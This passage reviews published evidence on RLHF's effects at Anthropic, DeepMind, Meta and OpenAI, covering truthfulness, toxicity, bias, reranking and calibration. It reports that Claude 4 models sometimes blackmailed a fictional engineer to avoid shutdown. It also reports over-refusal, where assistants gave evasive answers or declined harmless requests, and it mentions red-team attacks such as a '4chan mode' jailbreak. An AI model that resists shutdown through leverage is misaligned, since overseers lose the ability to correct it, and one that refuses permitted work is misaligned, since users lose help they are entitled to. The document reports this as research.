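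Some of the remaining overestimate may come from adding score differences across models. If one model scores two points above a second, and the second scores two points above a third, the scores imply that people would prefer the first to the third 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues expected the real rate to be lower. Any overestimate still left would be error in the reward model. A laboratory that reported only reward scores would therefore have overstated its preference gain.

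### Truthfulness

On MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models, and the gain grew with size. This fits OpenAI's results, in which only the smallest InstructGPT model failed to beat GPT-3. It also removes the objection that long, hedged answers inflated the scores, since models write nothing in MC1.

The gain was modest. Putting 50 worked examples in the prompt of a model without RLHF raised its score by more than twice as much, although that many examples may also show the model what kind of trick to expect. An earlier Anthropic model trained with context distillation, without any human comparisons, had already done better on the multiple-choice questions at the largest sizes, so only the difference between the context-distilled model and the RLHF model can be attributed to RLHF.

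Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest. They had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", which presumably accounts for some of the improvement. But they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The reward model had the same weakness. It chose the better reply in 86% of a set of test comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier, above the 75% that Google's researchers had reported for people, but its three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a fluent account of American presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, over a reply that admitted not knowing.

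Such errors limit the method because training does not penalise mistakes too subtle for the judge to notice, and may reward the confident tone in which the model states them. Anthropic later studied a related problem, sycophancy, in which models tell people what they want to hear.

### Performance on other tasks

Anthropic trained without the ordinary text that OpenAI had mixed in to limit the alignment tax, and found that RLHF's effect on other tasks depended on model size. It measured average accuracy across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Without worked examples in the prompt, the smaller models lost accuracy after RLHF, some severely, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models gained. With worked examples, those two models did about as well as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion parameters and called the gains an "alignment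 bonus". They warned that research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

The researchers cautioned that nearly all the feedback concerned replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited the largest model best. A small model trained on feedback about small models' replies might have lost less.

The two laboratories' results conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's worst losses came on reading comprehension and translation, which require written answers, while most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. TriviaQA, which also requires written answers, was the only one of Anthropic's seven tests on which its large models did not improve. Larger size may therefore remove the alignment tax on multiple-choice tests but not on tests that require written answers. The results do differ on HellaSwag, the only test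 in both sets of results discussed here, where PPO alone lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model but Anthropic's large models improved.

Bai and colleagues also applied ordinary RLHF, with almost no code in the feedback, to models already trained on Python code. Again, the small models became worse, this time at writing working functions, and the large ones became better. A prompt containing a couple of coding examples, without RLHF, helped slightly more than RLHF did.

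### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Whereas OpenAI had put helpfulness first during training, Anthropic also trained for harmlessness and found that the two goals conflicted. A reward model trained on data for only one goal did much worse than chance at picking the reply that better met the other. Training on a mixture largely solved this for big reward models. When Anthropic gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

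The assistants were harder to balance. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they collected the data. Red-teamers always chose the more harmful reply, so each conversation got worse as it went on, and the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to someone who persists. A flat refusal was easy to learn and received nearly the highest possible score.

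The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They recommended that others have red-teamers choose the better reply. They partly reduced their own model's avoidance by using more helpfulness prompts during RLHF, but the final model still declined to say who the most beautiful person was because it was "just an AI". The harmlessness data did have an effect, since the model trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

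When the researchers asked models to complete sentences about people of different races and religions, RLHF made the completions more positive about every group, but they could not tell whether it had reduced bias by narrowing the gaps between groups. Their sentiment classifier was also crude, giving a score near zero to a sentence that described an atheist as sceptical of religious dogma and guided by reason.

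For gender, they compared how likely a model was to complete "For work, the lady is a" and "For work, the gentleman is a" with the same occupation. For each occupation *O* they calculated

$$B_O = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{(f,m)} \log\frac{P(O \mid f)}{P(O \mid m)}$$

where the sum runs over twelve pairs of female and male words, *f* and *m*, and *P* is the probability the model gives to the occupation after each word. A value of zero means no difference on average. They then averaged the size of *B_O*, ignoring its sign, over 76 occupations. The RLHF models scored *higher* than the context-distilled ones, meaning more bias, and their biases closely tracked those of the models they started from. They behaved much like context-distilled models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest words more strongly. RLHF seems to have sharpened existing associations by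 making the model more certain in general, which is also how OpenAI's researchers explained InstructGPT's bias scores under the respectful prompt.

### Red teaming at three sizes

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger Anthropic RLHF models were harder to provoke into harmful replies. They had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts against models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four kinds of assistant at each size: a base model prompted with one sample conversation, a base model prompted with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, a rejection-sampling model and an RLHF model. The workers did not know which kind they were talking to. After each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the researchers also recorded the lowest harmlessness score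 a reward model gave any of the assistant's replies.

RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they grew larger, according to the reward model's scores, while the other three kinds of model showed no trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend for any kind of model. The paper's abstract reports the reward-model result, which is the weaker evidence because RLHF had trained these models to maximise that kind of score. Each RLHF model also learned from a reward model of its own size, so the trend could reflect better reward models as much as larger assistants.

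The human ratings have problems too. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, agreement among the four raters, including the original attacker, was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. This much disagreement could hide a real but modest effect of model size.

Rejection sampling resisted attacks best overall, though at 52 billion parameters RLHF matched it on the reward model's scores. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models were often harmless because they were evasive. The longer prompt made almost no difference, even though earlier Anthropic work had found that it reduced toxicity. The researchers suggested that the fixed sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a person who adapts to each reply. If so, a gain on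 that benchmark does not imply a gain against determined users.

RLHF lowered average harm, but the model still gave many harmful replies, and Anthropic's staff found attacks that the crowdworkers had missed. The RLHF model wrote offensive text when asked to enter "4chan mode", named after the internet forum. As with InstructGPT, training the model to do what people ask had made it easier to get harmful output by requesting it.

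### How far the training carries over

Anthropic's later work suggests that the difference between training conversations and other uses mattered more than it seemed in 2022. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of using tools such as email. That had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it did not cover a model acting on its own.

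Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model then used for RLHF worked even less well, which the researchers attributed to the reward model being poor at evaluating such situations. When the transcripts also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

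Training on conversations in which Claude advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma generalized best. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to roughly 1%, about as far as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit. Adding tool descriptions to existing chat-based reinforcement learning also helped, though the tasks never required the tools. Most of these experiments used supervised training, and all used Anthropic's own models, so they do not test the 2022 recipe directly. Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to replicate the results.

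Narrower fixes have sometimes generalised well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraged by the company's broader efforts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

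## DeepMind's Sparrow: rules, cited evidence and bias

DeepMind's researchers asked raters narrower questions than OpenAI or Anthropic had. For Sparrow, a chatbot introduced in September 2022 in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, they had raters judge one written rule at a time and showed them the web text behind its factual claims. Raters preferred Sparrow to prompted versions of the same base model and found it harder to trick into breaking the rules. But most of the improvement in well-supported answers came from generating several answers and choosing the best, and reinforcement learning made its answers more stereotyped on a test of bias.

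### Rules, evidence and training

DeepMind trained Sparrow only from the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, so the results don't show how the gains vary with model size. The baseline was Chinchilla with a handwritten prompt containing a sample conversation, in which the assistant sends a user with a tingling leg to a doctor, corrects a sexist analogy and explains that it has no body. The prompt therefore steered the baseline towards some of the desired behaviour before any training.

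The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". They drew on published work about harmful language and advice from an in-house legal expert, because the prompted model rarely wrote anything harmful unless provoked. Raters had two main tasks. In one, they chose the best of several replies. In the other, they tried to make the chatbot break one assigned rule and recorded whether it did. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these adversarial conversations.

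Narrow rules made raters' judgements more consistent. When raters reassessed conversations for breaches of any specific harm rule, their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for one general rule against harm. A classifier trained on rule-by-rule labels ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label.

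DeepMind used the rule-by-rule labels to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. Separate preference reward models predicted which replies people would like. During reinforcement learning, a reply *s* to a conversation *c* earned

$$R(s \mid c) = \tilde{R}_{pr}(s \mid c) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{R}_{rule_i}(s \mid c) - (\lambda T + \mu I)$$

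Here *R_pr* is the preference score and *R_rule_i* is the score for following rule *i* of *n*. The tildes mark scores that the researchers rescaled to make them comparable. *T* is the reply's length in tokens, and *I* is 1 if its format is invalid and 0 otherwise. The weight *λ* is small and *μ* is large. The length penalty discouraged long answers, which had complicated InstructGPT's truthfulness results.

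DeepMind used advantage actor-critic (A2C) instead of PPO, a similar algorithm that includes clipping. A KL penalty again kept the model near its starting point. Sparrow also generated the user's turns during training, in conversations that began with real questions, raters' attacks or hostile questions generated by Chinchilla.

For factual questions, Sparrow could search Google and read an extract of up to 500 characters from a result. Raters saw the same extract beside the reply.

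### Reranking as an alternative to reinforcement learning

Developers can use a reward model without reinforcement learning by generating several answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. DeepMind called this method reranking, and Anthropic called it rejection sampling. It requires extra computation for every answer, whereas reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation during training but adds none afterwards.

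DeepMind had already compared the two on GopherCite, Sparrow's 280-billion-parameter predecessor, which answers a single question and backs the answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed both tests. The short questions came from Google searches and the requests for explanations from a Reddit forum.

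| GopherCite version | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| RL, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| RL, best of 64 (short questions) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the model gave one answer. Reranking the SFT model's answers added twice that on explanations and nearly three times that on short questions. With reranking, reinforcement learning brought no further gain on short questions. Menick and colleagues suggested that this was because reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, leaving less to choose from, and because they had weighted training towards explanations. There were only 115 short questions and 121 explanations, so the 90% intervals are six to eight points either way. Preference followed a similar pattern. When each model's answer was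 selected from 64 candidates, raters preferred the SFT model's answers to human-written ones 49.5% of the time on short questions and 41.7% on explanations, compared with 44.1% and 42.9% for the RL model.

Sparrow used both methods. It generated eight candidates, half with search results and half without, and picked the one with the highest value of

$$R_{rerank} = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\bar{R}_{pr}}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{rule_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

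The first factor is the estimated chance that a person would prefer the candidate to one with the average preference score, *R̄_pr*. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the candidate follows each rule. Because this mean covers many rules, a single violation lowers the score only slightly. With 23 rules, a candidate with a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the others keeps 82% of its score.

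DeepMind measured how often raters found Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by the evidence it cited. The last column gives how often each system supplied evidence when raters thought a question needed it.

| System | Supported and plausible (%) | Supplied evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 57 | 84 |
| Prompted model, always searching | 61 | 100 |
| RL, best of two | 68 | 87 |
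| Prompted model, choosing when to search | 70 | 70 |
| Prompted model, best of eight | 71 | 88 |
| SFT, best of eight | 76 | 91 |
| RL, best of eight (Sparrow) | 78 | 84 |

Sparrow beat the always-searching baseline by 17 points. Reranking the prompted model's answers accounts for ten of those points, SFT for five and reinforcement learning for the last two, which is well within the margin of error. The paper labels its margins for these rates as 90% intervals, but they are the size of one standard error, and a 90% interval around Sparrow's 78% would run from about 73% to 83%. The measure also excludes answers given without evidence, which may be why the prompted model scored nine points higher when it could choose when to search.

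This doesn't make human feedback less useful, since the reward models that ranked the candidates learned from people's judgements. But if a laboratory compares reranked answers from a system trained with reinforcement learning to a single answer from a system trained without it, the laboratory will credit reinforcement learning with gains that reranking alone could have produced.

The evidence on preference is better. Raters, all British residents with degrees, compared each system's reply with two from the prompted model, one with search and one without. Reranking helped the prompted, SFT and RL models, and the RL model with eight candidates did best. In a separate experiment, the researchers turned off search and reranking and applied reinforcement learning directly to Chinchilla. Raters still preferred the trained models to prompted Chinchilla. The preference gain therefore recurred at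 a third laboratory with a different base model, algorithm and pool of judges.

Raters' preferences did not closely match the quality of the evidence. On the explanation questions, they chose Sparrow over GopherCite 63% of the time, although GopherCite gave supported and plausible answers to 59% of the questions and a version of Sparrow that always searched did so for 54%.

### Which rules improved

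When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts that model's rate at 20%, or two and a half times Sparrow's. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced violations, so reinforcement learning does not explain the whole drop.

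This result is only partly about toxicity. Of the 18 rules tested, seven concerned offensive or hateful language, four pretending to be human, and seven misinformation and professional advice. The chatbot had the most room to improve on the rules about pretending to be human. In the data used to train the rule model, it broke the rule against claiming feelings or opinions in 41% of rated conversations and the rule against threats in 9%.

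Training did not help with the five rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Three of these are among the seven rules on offensive language. The researchers offered several explanations. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to justify medical advice or even stereotypes, and the researchers had not blocked forums. To protect raters' well-being, they had also collected less data on some rules. Many people who supplied preference judgements had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them.

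The shortage of data does not explain the pattern well, because the rules on financial advice and sexual aggression are not on the list but had fewer ratings than similar rules that are. DeepMind had 1,013 ratings for financial advice, compared with 1,168 for the medical rule and 1,022 for the legal one. It had 284 for sexual aggression, compared with 546 for stereotypes and 562 for insults.

In the experiment without search or reranking, models trained only on rater preferences broke more rules than prompted Chinchilla. Adding the rule reward and hostile conversations to the training reduced violations. Anthropic had found a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so reducing harmful output seems to require training for it explicitly. Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's leaders, still described Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for deployment, according to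 VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

### Supported answers and true answers

"Supported and plausible" is a weaker standard than "true". Raters called an answer plausible if it was reasonable, on topic and possibly true, and supported if the extract convinced them the answer was correct. They did not have to check whether the source was reliable or whether other sources disagreed.

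On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible but only 22.4% truthful. Its base model, Gopher, was truthful more often (31.0%) but informative less often, and the share of answers that were both was about the same for the two models (22.2% and 21.2%). For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, citing a page that quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a model that must quote a source has little to cite for the true answer, because web pages rarely deny such claims. They ran this test on the SFT model with reranking, so it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

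DeepMind had people hold 200 conversations based on factual questions, half with Sparrow and half with the prompted model without search. Some of the researchers then fact-checked the replies. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% of the prompted model's. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies simply "true", compared with 44% of the prompted model's.

The differences are large, but Sparrow's developers did the rating, and the evidence shown beside its replies would usually have revealed which system they were judging. More importantly, only Sparrow could search the web, so the comparison is evidence for the system as a whole and cannot show that human feedback made the model more truthful.

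DeepMind's multiple-choice TruthfulQA test is more useful here because DeepMind ran it without search. Both the SFT and RL models scored higher than prompted Chinchilla, which fits the gain Anthropic found in its larger models. But the SFT model improved without reinforcement learning, and the prompt had already raised Chinchilla's score. DeepMind also found no significant alignment tax on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. MMLU is also multiple choice, so it would not show the kind of loss that OpenAI saw on tasks requiring written answers.

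### Bias across many answers

A rule can stop a chatbot from saying that women make bad scientists, but not from naming mostly men when people ask about notable scientists. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls a single harmful output an instance harm and a harmful pattern across many outputs a distributional harm. Writing "he was a doctor" once is harmless, but a model that makes nearly every doctor male reinforces a stereotype. Raters who judge one conversation at a time cannot see such a pattern, so their feedback does little to correct it.

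DeepMind looked for these patterns with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions lack the information needed to answer them. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *BBQ* page, the question is whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, and the right answer is "Can't be determined". The bias score for ambiguous questions is

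$$s_{ambig} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2M_S}{M_S + M_C} - 1\right)$$

where *M_S* is the number of answers that fit the stereotype and *M_C* the number that go against it. A score of 0 means no net bias, and 1 means a stereotyped answer every time.

Reinforcement learning doubled the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65% because the trained model was less likely to answer "I don't know". Dividing each bias score by its error rate gives about 0.38 before reinforcement learning and 0.29 after, so the trained model guessed much more often, but its guesses were, if anything, slightly less skewed toward stereotypes. These averages imply that, per 100 ambiguous questions, stereotyped answers rose from about 9 to 22 and answers against the stereotype from about 4 to 13.

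The BBQ setup was somewhat artificial, because the prompted model declined to answer every question until the researchers added five solved examples to its prompt. On Winogender, which does not offer "I don't know" as an option, the bias score also rose, from 0.06 to 0.10. OpenAI had found no significant change in bias with InstructGPT, and Anthropic had found stronger gender associations, so none of the three laboratories had good evidence in 2022 that RLHF reduced bias.

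OpenAI later found a reduction in bias in a different setting. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, replayed users' requests to ChatGPT under different names and had a language model judge whether the differences between replies reflected harmful stereotypes. Across four models, these biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. The language model's ratings matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race.

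This result is compatible with DeepMind's, because a model does best on ambiguous BBQ questions by declining to guess and on the name test by giving everyone the same good answer. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told a user called Melissa that "44:4" was a ratio of adults to infants, and told a user called Anthony that it was a ratio involving chromosomes. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

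Bias triggered by less obvious cues, such as dialect, seems harder to reduce. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that training with human feedback weakened models' overt stereotypes about African Americans but had no clear effect on their prejudice against speakers of African American English. Reward models may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are about 4% less accurate on text in that dialect and tend to score it lower, which would push any model trained with them towards standard English.

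## Meta's Llama 2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4: gains reported for released products

In 2023 Meta and OpenAI reported large improvements in truthfulness and toxicity for models they were releasing to the public. Meta published scores for its base and chat models at four sizes. Neither company published matching scores for its model after SFT alone, so the results are good evidence that post-training as a whole worked, but much weaker evidence of how much RLHF contributed.

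### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes base models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and a chat version of each. Meta publicly released three of the four sizes but held back the 34-billion-parameter models because it had not had time to red-team them sufficiently.

Meta collected 27,540 example answers for the SFT stage. It stopped there because the resulting model's answers were often as good as the ones its annotators wrote, and it put more of its effort into collecting comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model and marked how much better the chosen one was. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released, and added Anthropic's and other public data to them.

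Anthropic had found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It also changed the loss so that a strong preference had to produce a larger gap in score:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b) - m\big)$$

The symbols are the same as in OpenAI's loss, except for the added margin *m*, which is larger when the annotator called the chosen reply "significantly better". With a margin of one, a reward model that scores the preferred reply two points higher has a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13, so training continues to push the scores apart.

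During PPO, Meta combined the scores from its two reward models. It used an answer's safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers. On prompts without a risk tag, the unsafe answers it missed would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. Meta then rescaled the reward and subtracted a KL penalty, as OpenAI had.

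Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth RLHF version, when it added PPO. It used rejection sampling to train the model rather than to choose which reply to show. Its 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each training prompt, and Meta then fine-tuned the model on the answers that scored highest.

Safety training also included example answers to hostile prompts. In another step, context distillation, Meta trained the model on answers it had given with an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". These instructions sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta used the answer given with the instruction only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

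### Truthfulness and toxicity at four sizes

Touvron and colleagues ran TruthfulQA and ToxiGen on every model and scored both automatically. In the table, TruthfulQA scores are the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, and ToxiGen scores are the percentage of outputs scored as toxic.

| Parameters | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | Gain (points) | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, chat |
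|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.29 | 57.04 | 23.75 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| 13 billion | 41.86 | 62.18 | 20.32 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| 34 billion | 43.45 | 67.20 | 23.75 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| 70 billion | 50.18 | 64.14 | 13.96 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

Truthfulness improved at every size of Llama 2-Chat, but the largest model gained least. It started highest and so had less room to improve, but post-training also removed a smaller share of its failures, 28% compared with 36%, 35% and 42% at the three smaller sizes. It finished three points below the 34-billion-parameter model, but that difference is about 25 questions and could be chance.

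Anthropic's gain on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA grew with model size. Meta's training could have hidden a similar trend, because only the 70-billion-parameter model wrote answers for rejection sampling, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of those answers. The four rows are therefore not independent runs of the same training method. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this distillation for later work.

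Llama 2's base models became more truthful with size, unlike GPT-3. The largest scored 50% on TruthfulQA. The benchmark's creators had estimated about the same score for an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, although their estimate was for the multiple-choice version.

Toxicity on ToxiGen fell to within 0.02 points of zero for all four sizes of Llama 2-Chat, too low for the test to distinguish the models. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, but OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first, while Meta trained for safety directly. The two companies also used different tests.

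These scores don't show how much RLHF itself contributed, because SFT, the example safe answers, rejection sampling, PPO and context distillation all separate the two columns for each test. Touvron and colleagues noticed early on that the model learned quickly from the example safe answers, and that its safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's. They switched to RLHF after only a few thousand such examples. SFT could therefore account for much of the fall in toxicity, especially since some open assistants have reached very low toxicity with SFT alone.

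Touvron and colleagues found smaller gains in the instruction-tuned versions of two rival 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon and MPT. Compared with their base models, Falcon's toxicity fell from 14.53% to 7.89% and MPT's from 22.32% to 16.33%. Falcon's truthfulness rose by two points and MPT's by one, compared with 24 for Llama 2-Chat of the same size. The three models had different base models and training data, so the comparison cannot identify which part of Meta's process made the difference.

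Meta came closest to isolating an effect of RLHF when it compared two versions of Llama 2-Chat, only one of which was trained on hostile prompts during RLHF. That version had higher safety scores on average and fewer very low ones, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. But Meta measured safety with its own safety reward model, which had also guided the training. The truthfulness scores may also be too high, since automatic scoring had overstated InstructGPT's gains on the same benchmark.

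### Three judges of preference

Meta measured preference mainly against other companies' assistants. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. Without the ties, Llama 2-Chat's win rate is 53%, a lead of only 18 Elo points.

Automatic judges rated Llama 2-Chat more highly than human raters did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time, a lead of at least 70 Elo points. The margin was wider still with Meta's own reward models, which Touvron and colleagues expected because those models had helped to train Llama 2-Chat. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement between automatic and human judgments. The automatic evaluation used 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, while the human evaluation used about 4,000 helpfulness prompts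 that contained no coding or reasoning tasks.

GPT-4 was also a weak judge of individual comparisons. On Meta's test set for helpfulness, it picked the reply the annotator preferred only 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model. Many of these pairs were close, and the reward model's accuracy rose to 80.7% when the annotator rated one reply significantly better. A judge that is often wrong can still give a fair average over hundreds of prompts, but only if its errors are not biased towards one model.

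Human raters often disagreed with each other too. Their agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was near the bottom of that range for the comparison with ChatGPT, in which the two models performed similarly. Agreement on whether Llama 2-Chat's answers were safe averaged 0.92, partly because few of them were unsafe.

Llama 2-Chat's draw with ChatGPT is not a test of RLHF, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT with RLHF. The changes between versions of Llama 2-Chat are more relevant. According to the reward models, it overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety only after the third RLHF version, so RLHF seems to have improved on SFT. To guard against over-optimisation, Meta had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores tracked the ratings well. It also checked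 its models with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence from its own reward models' scores.

Touvron and colleagues credited RLHF with much of Llama 2-Chat's quality. Many of them had at first preferred supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but they came to think that people are better at comparing answers than at writing them. SFT teaches a model to imitate its annotators' poor answers along with the good ones, whereas a reward model learns to give the poor ones low scores. To illustrate this, they showed that reward scores rose from version to version as the worst answers disappeared. They did not report human win rates for Llama 2-Chat against its own SFT version, the comparison OpenAI had made for InstructGPT.

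### False refusals

A model that refused every request would produce no toxic text, so low toxicity means little without a measure of which requests the model still answers. Meta defined a false refusal as declining a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. It trained six versions of the model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the amount of safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. Meta described the safety examples as RLHF data but trained these six versions with its supervised method, so the experiment tests the effect of the data rather than PPO.

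Safety scores rose sharply as the researchers added safety data, and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but false refusals became more common. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused a far higher share of 210 harmless requests that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The model had particular trouble with words like "bomb" that often appear in unsafe text.

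The steady helpfulness scores therefore did not reflect a real drawback. A change that affects one ordinary request in 2,000 barely moves an average, but it may matter a lot to someone who often asks about sensitive subjects. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the safety tuning sometimes went too far and that users might find the model overly cautious.

Short answers can also lower harm scores. In a human evaluation with about 2,000 hostile prompts, Falcon gave unsafe answers 3.88% of the time and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat did so 4.45% of the time. Falcon's replies were usually only one or two sentences long, which left less room for unsafe content. Raters gave it a much lower average score because many of its safe answers were unhelpful.

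### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company could repeat the work or use the results to study the effect of size.

OpenAI compared GPT-4's truthfulness before and after RLHF post-training, using a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the model after RLHF did much better. For example, when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, it chose "Yes" instead of the proverb. It still got some subtler questions wrong. When asked for the surname of a musician called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins.

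GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF probably did not come from greater knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exams for GPT-4, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. That fits Anthropic's and DeepMind's finding that RLHF did little harm to large models on multiple-choice tests. Post-training may have made GPT-4 more likely to choose an answer its existing knowledge supported over a familiar saying. The improvement could also be partly or wholly spurious if test questions had slipped into the training data. TruthfulQA had been public since 2021, and OpenAI noted that it had not checked the RLHF data for this contamination.

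Post-training made GPT-4 worse at estimating its own accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU by grouping the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and checking how many in each group were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but the match was significantly worse after post-training.

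OpenAI did not explain the loss of calibration, but the RLHF objective suggests a likely cause. Ordinary language model training encourages calibration because its loss is lowest when the model gives each possible next word its true probability. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy is the starting model reweighted by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. If one of two answers earns 2*β* more reward than the other, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 60% becomes 92%. The model becomes more confident even if the answer is no more likely to be true. In a related change, Llama 2-Chat kept giving the same answer to factual questions after RLHF, even at temperatures that would normally produce more variety.

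This sharpening cannot by itself explain the gain on TruthfulQA, because raising a model's confidence in its first choice does not change which answer ranks first. Truthfulness measured by the number of correct answers can therefore improve while the model's confidence becomes a less reliable sign of which answers are correct.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3.5 had a different base model and had also gone through RLHF. The drop could come from better pretraining, better safety training or both. Outside researchers have also found that the toxicity of both models depends heavily on the prompt.

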